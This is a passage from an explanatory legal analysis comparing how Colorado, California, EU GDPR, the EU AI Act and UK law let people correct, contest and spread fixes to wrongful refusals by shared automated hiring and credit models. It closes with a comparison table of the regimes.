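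The draft distinguishes a tool that malfunctioned from one that worked as designed but relied on the wrong factors. After a malfunction, the review may include correcting the tool and redoing the decision. If the design is flawed, the reviewer would normally decide whether the person's own evidence changes the outcome. The person may get the flat or the job, but the tool stays the same. In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses someone a store card, and the reviewer finds that the tool worked properly and the credit score was below the threshold. The review can end there, without anyone asking whether the threshold makes sense.

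Suppose a shared model wrongly refuses 2,000 qualified people across 200 employers in a year, 80 of them ask for a review and 40 of the reviews succeed. Human review has then helped 2% of the people wrongly refused. Under the draft, each employer must record why it overruled the tool, so the employers would together hold 40 written accounts of the same fault, but nobody has to put them together.

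The GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision, and the UK keeps these safeguards. After the SCHUFA ruling, people may be able to use them against the vendor, which would at least bring complaints from many deployers' customers to one company. California instead gives people a right to opt out of the tool before the decision. This could be valuable with a shared model, because someone it has already rejected could ask the next company to judge them another way. But a business can avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer. It can also refuse opt-outs in hiring if its tool works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate, so the people who most need an alternative to a shared hiring model may not get one.

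### Telling the other deployers

Article 19 of the GDPR goes further than any American rule on spreading corrections. A company that corrects or erases personal data must tell each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The person doesn't have to ask or name the recipients, and there is no six-month limit. The person can also ask who the recipients are. In 2023 the Court of Justice held in a case against the Austrian postal service that people are normally entitled to the recipients' names.

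In Europe, the bureau would therefore have to tell the card company that refused Pruitt the previous August about her correction, which American law would not require. There seem to be no published figures on how often companies comply with the European requirement. A recipient that learns of the error does not have to reopen its decision.

Article 19 also works less well if a vendor keeps each employer's records separate and handles them only on that employer's behalf. An employer that corrects an applicant's work history must tell everyone it sent the data to, but that doesn't include the vendor's other clients. The correction reaches those clients if the vendor keeps a single profile of the applicant for all of them. Whether Eightfold does this is the fact in dispute in the American suit against it.

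Correcting personal data does not repair a model, and Article 19 of the GDPR does not cover model faults. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a vendor that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform the deployers. To help vendors spot faults, the Act also requires deployers to monitor the system and inform the vendor where relevant, and requires vendors to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use.

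The duty applies only when a system breaches the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, and a model can treat some people badly without breaching any of them. The vendor doesn't have to notify people who were refused, and deployers don't have to reconsider their cases. The duty and the requirements are unlikely to apply to hiring or credit software before December 2027.

Colorado's 2024 Act had a similar duty. A vendor that discovered its system had probably caused discrimination, or received a credible report of it from a deployer, had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of. One applicant's complaint could therefore have led the vendor to notify all its customers, though only if the fault amounted to discrimination. The 2026 Act removed this duty.

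In its place, the 2026 Act requires a vendor to tell deployers within a reasonable time about material updates and about changes to the tool's intended use, limitations or risk controls. The vendor can do this in public release notes if it sends each deployer direct notice of them. It doesn't have to tell the people who were refused anything. A vendor that fixed a fault could announce improved handling of employment gaps without saying how many applicants the old version had wrongly rejected, and those applicants wouldn't learn that their decisions were worth reopening.

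The Act does not require a deployer to report errors to the vendor or to other deployers. Under the August draft, a deployer would have to correct the person's data in "its existing systems", but not copies held elsewhere. California also requires a business to pass the correction to the service providers that hold the data for it. A vendor would then fix that client's copy, but not necessarily the copies it holds for other clients.

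### Who can sue

Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new duties. Until 2030, the office must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about 16 hours a week. Credit bureaus granted less relief after federal enforcement weakened, so the effect of Colorado's law may depend heavily on how the office uses those hours. From January 2028, the office must publish how many cases it has brought and how many times it has given companies a chance to fix violations.

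People can still sue in Colorado under older laws. The Act confirms that both vendors and deployers can be liable for discrimination under existing state law, divides liability between them by fault, and voids contract terms that would shift one's liability for its own conduct to the other. A vendor therefore can't use a contract to make employers pay for a discriminatory model it built. These liability rules may do more to change shared models than the new notice and review rights, but they only help people protected by discrimination law.

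California's rules are also for officials to enforce. Its privacy law lets individuals sue over certain data breaches but not over automated decisions.

In Europe, anyone harmed by a breach of the GDPR can sue for compensation, including for distress, and a nonprofit can act for them. A regulator can also order a company to change or stop a practice, which would help everyone the model is used to judge. The UK has similar rights, but its Supreme Court made mass claims harder in 2021 by blocking a suit against Google on behalf of millions of iPhone users.

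The AI Act itself provides no compensation for people who are refused. They can complain to a regulator, and consumer organisations can bring collective cases. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a companion proposal on liability.

### Federal moves against the state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. According to the National Law Review, the order singled out Colorado's 2024 Act as an example of excessive regulation. The AI company xAI challenged the Act in federal court, and on 27 April 2026 the court suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the state's attorney general. Less than three weeks later, Colorado replaced the Act with a law that dropped the discrimination duties at the centre of the suit.

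An executive order cannot cancel a state law, though an act of Congress could. In July 2025, however, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Congress does not appear to have passed any general override of state AI laws by early December 2026.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act's older override of state law may matter more. It bars states from adding requirements on several subjects the Act already regulates, including what companies must do after refusing someone because of a credit report (§ 1681t). In October 2025 the CFPB said it reads this ban broadly. A Colorado lender or landlord that relied on a credit report could argue that the ban displaces the state's extra notice duties. Colorado's act does not require any disclosure that federal law prohibits, but the federal ban stops states from imposing duties, which is different from forbidding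 companies to disclose. No court seems to have ruled on whether the ban applies this way. The argument for displacing state duties is weakest where no credit report is involved, as with many AI hiring tools if their vendors are not consumer reporting agencies.

### What one successful challenge would change

Kyle Behm, the applicant with bipolar disorder whom seven companies rejected after personality tests, had no false fact to correct.

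In Colorado from 2027, Behm could ask each company which tool it had used and learn within weeks that they shared a test. He could then ask each employer for a review, and any of them might interview him despite his result. The next applicant with the same condition would still face the same test, unless Behm or somebody else won a discrimination suit against the vendor. Under the GDPR, he might be able to contest the score with the vendor itself. The vendor would only have to reconsider him, but a regulator that learned of the case could order it to stop using the test. The AI Act could help the next applicant most directly, because a vendor that found the test in breach would have to fix or withdraw it everywhere, but Behm could not force the vendor to check for a breach.

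If the error had been a false fact in a profile that the vendor shared with all its clients, the GDPR would do the most for Behm himself, because Article 19 would require the vendor to report the correction to every employer that had received the profile.

The table compares the laws by feature. The Colorado column describes the 2026 Act, with points from the August draft rules marked as such.

| Feature | Colorado (from January 2027) | California (from January 2027) | EU GDPR | EU AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) | UK (since February 2026) |
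|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of refusal | Yes, within 30 days; reasons under the draft rules | No, only notice before use and an explanation on request | No general refusal letter; explanation on request | Notice that AI is in use; explanation on request | Information about the automated decision |
| Name and version of model | Yes, on request | No | No | No, but a public list of systems | No |
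| Correction of data | Yes, but not of scores | Yes | Yes, including scores according to regulators | No separate right | Yes |
| Human review | Yes, if commercially reasonable | Only if the business chooses it over an opt-out | Yes, for solely automated decisions | No individual right | Yes, for decisions without meaningful human involvement |
| Duty to tell other deployers | Vendor reports updates, not errors about a person | Correction goes only to the business's own service providers | Correction goes to every recipient of the data | Vendor reports breaches of the Act and corrects the system | Correction goes to every recipient of the data |
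| Who can sue over a breach | Attorney general | Privacy agency and attorney general | The person, nonprofits and regulators | Regulators and consumer organisations | The person and the regulator |
| Would one person's win help the next person refused elsewhere? | Not directly | No | Only if a regulator or court acts on the model | Yes, if it leads the vendor to find a breach | Only if the regulator or a court acts on the model |
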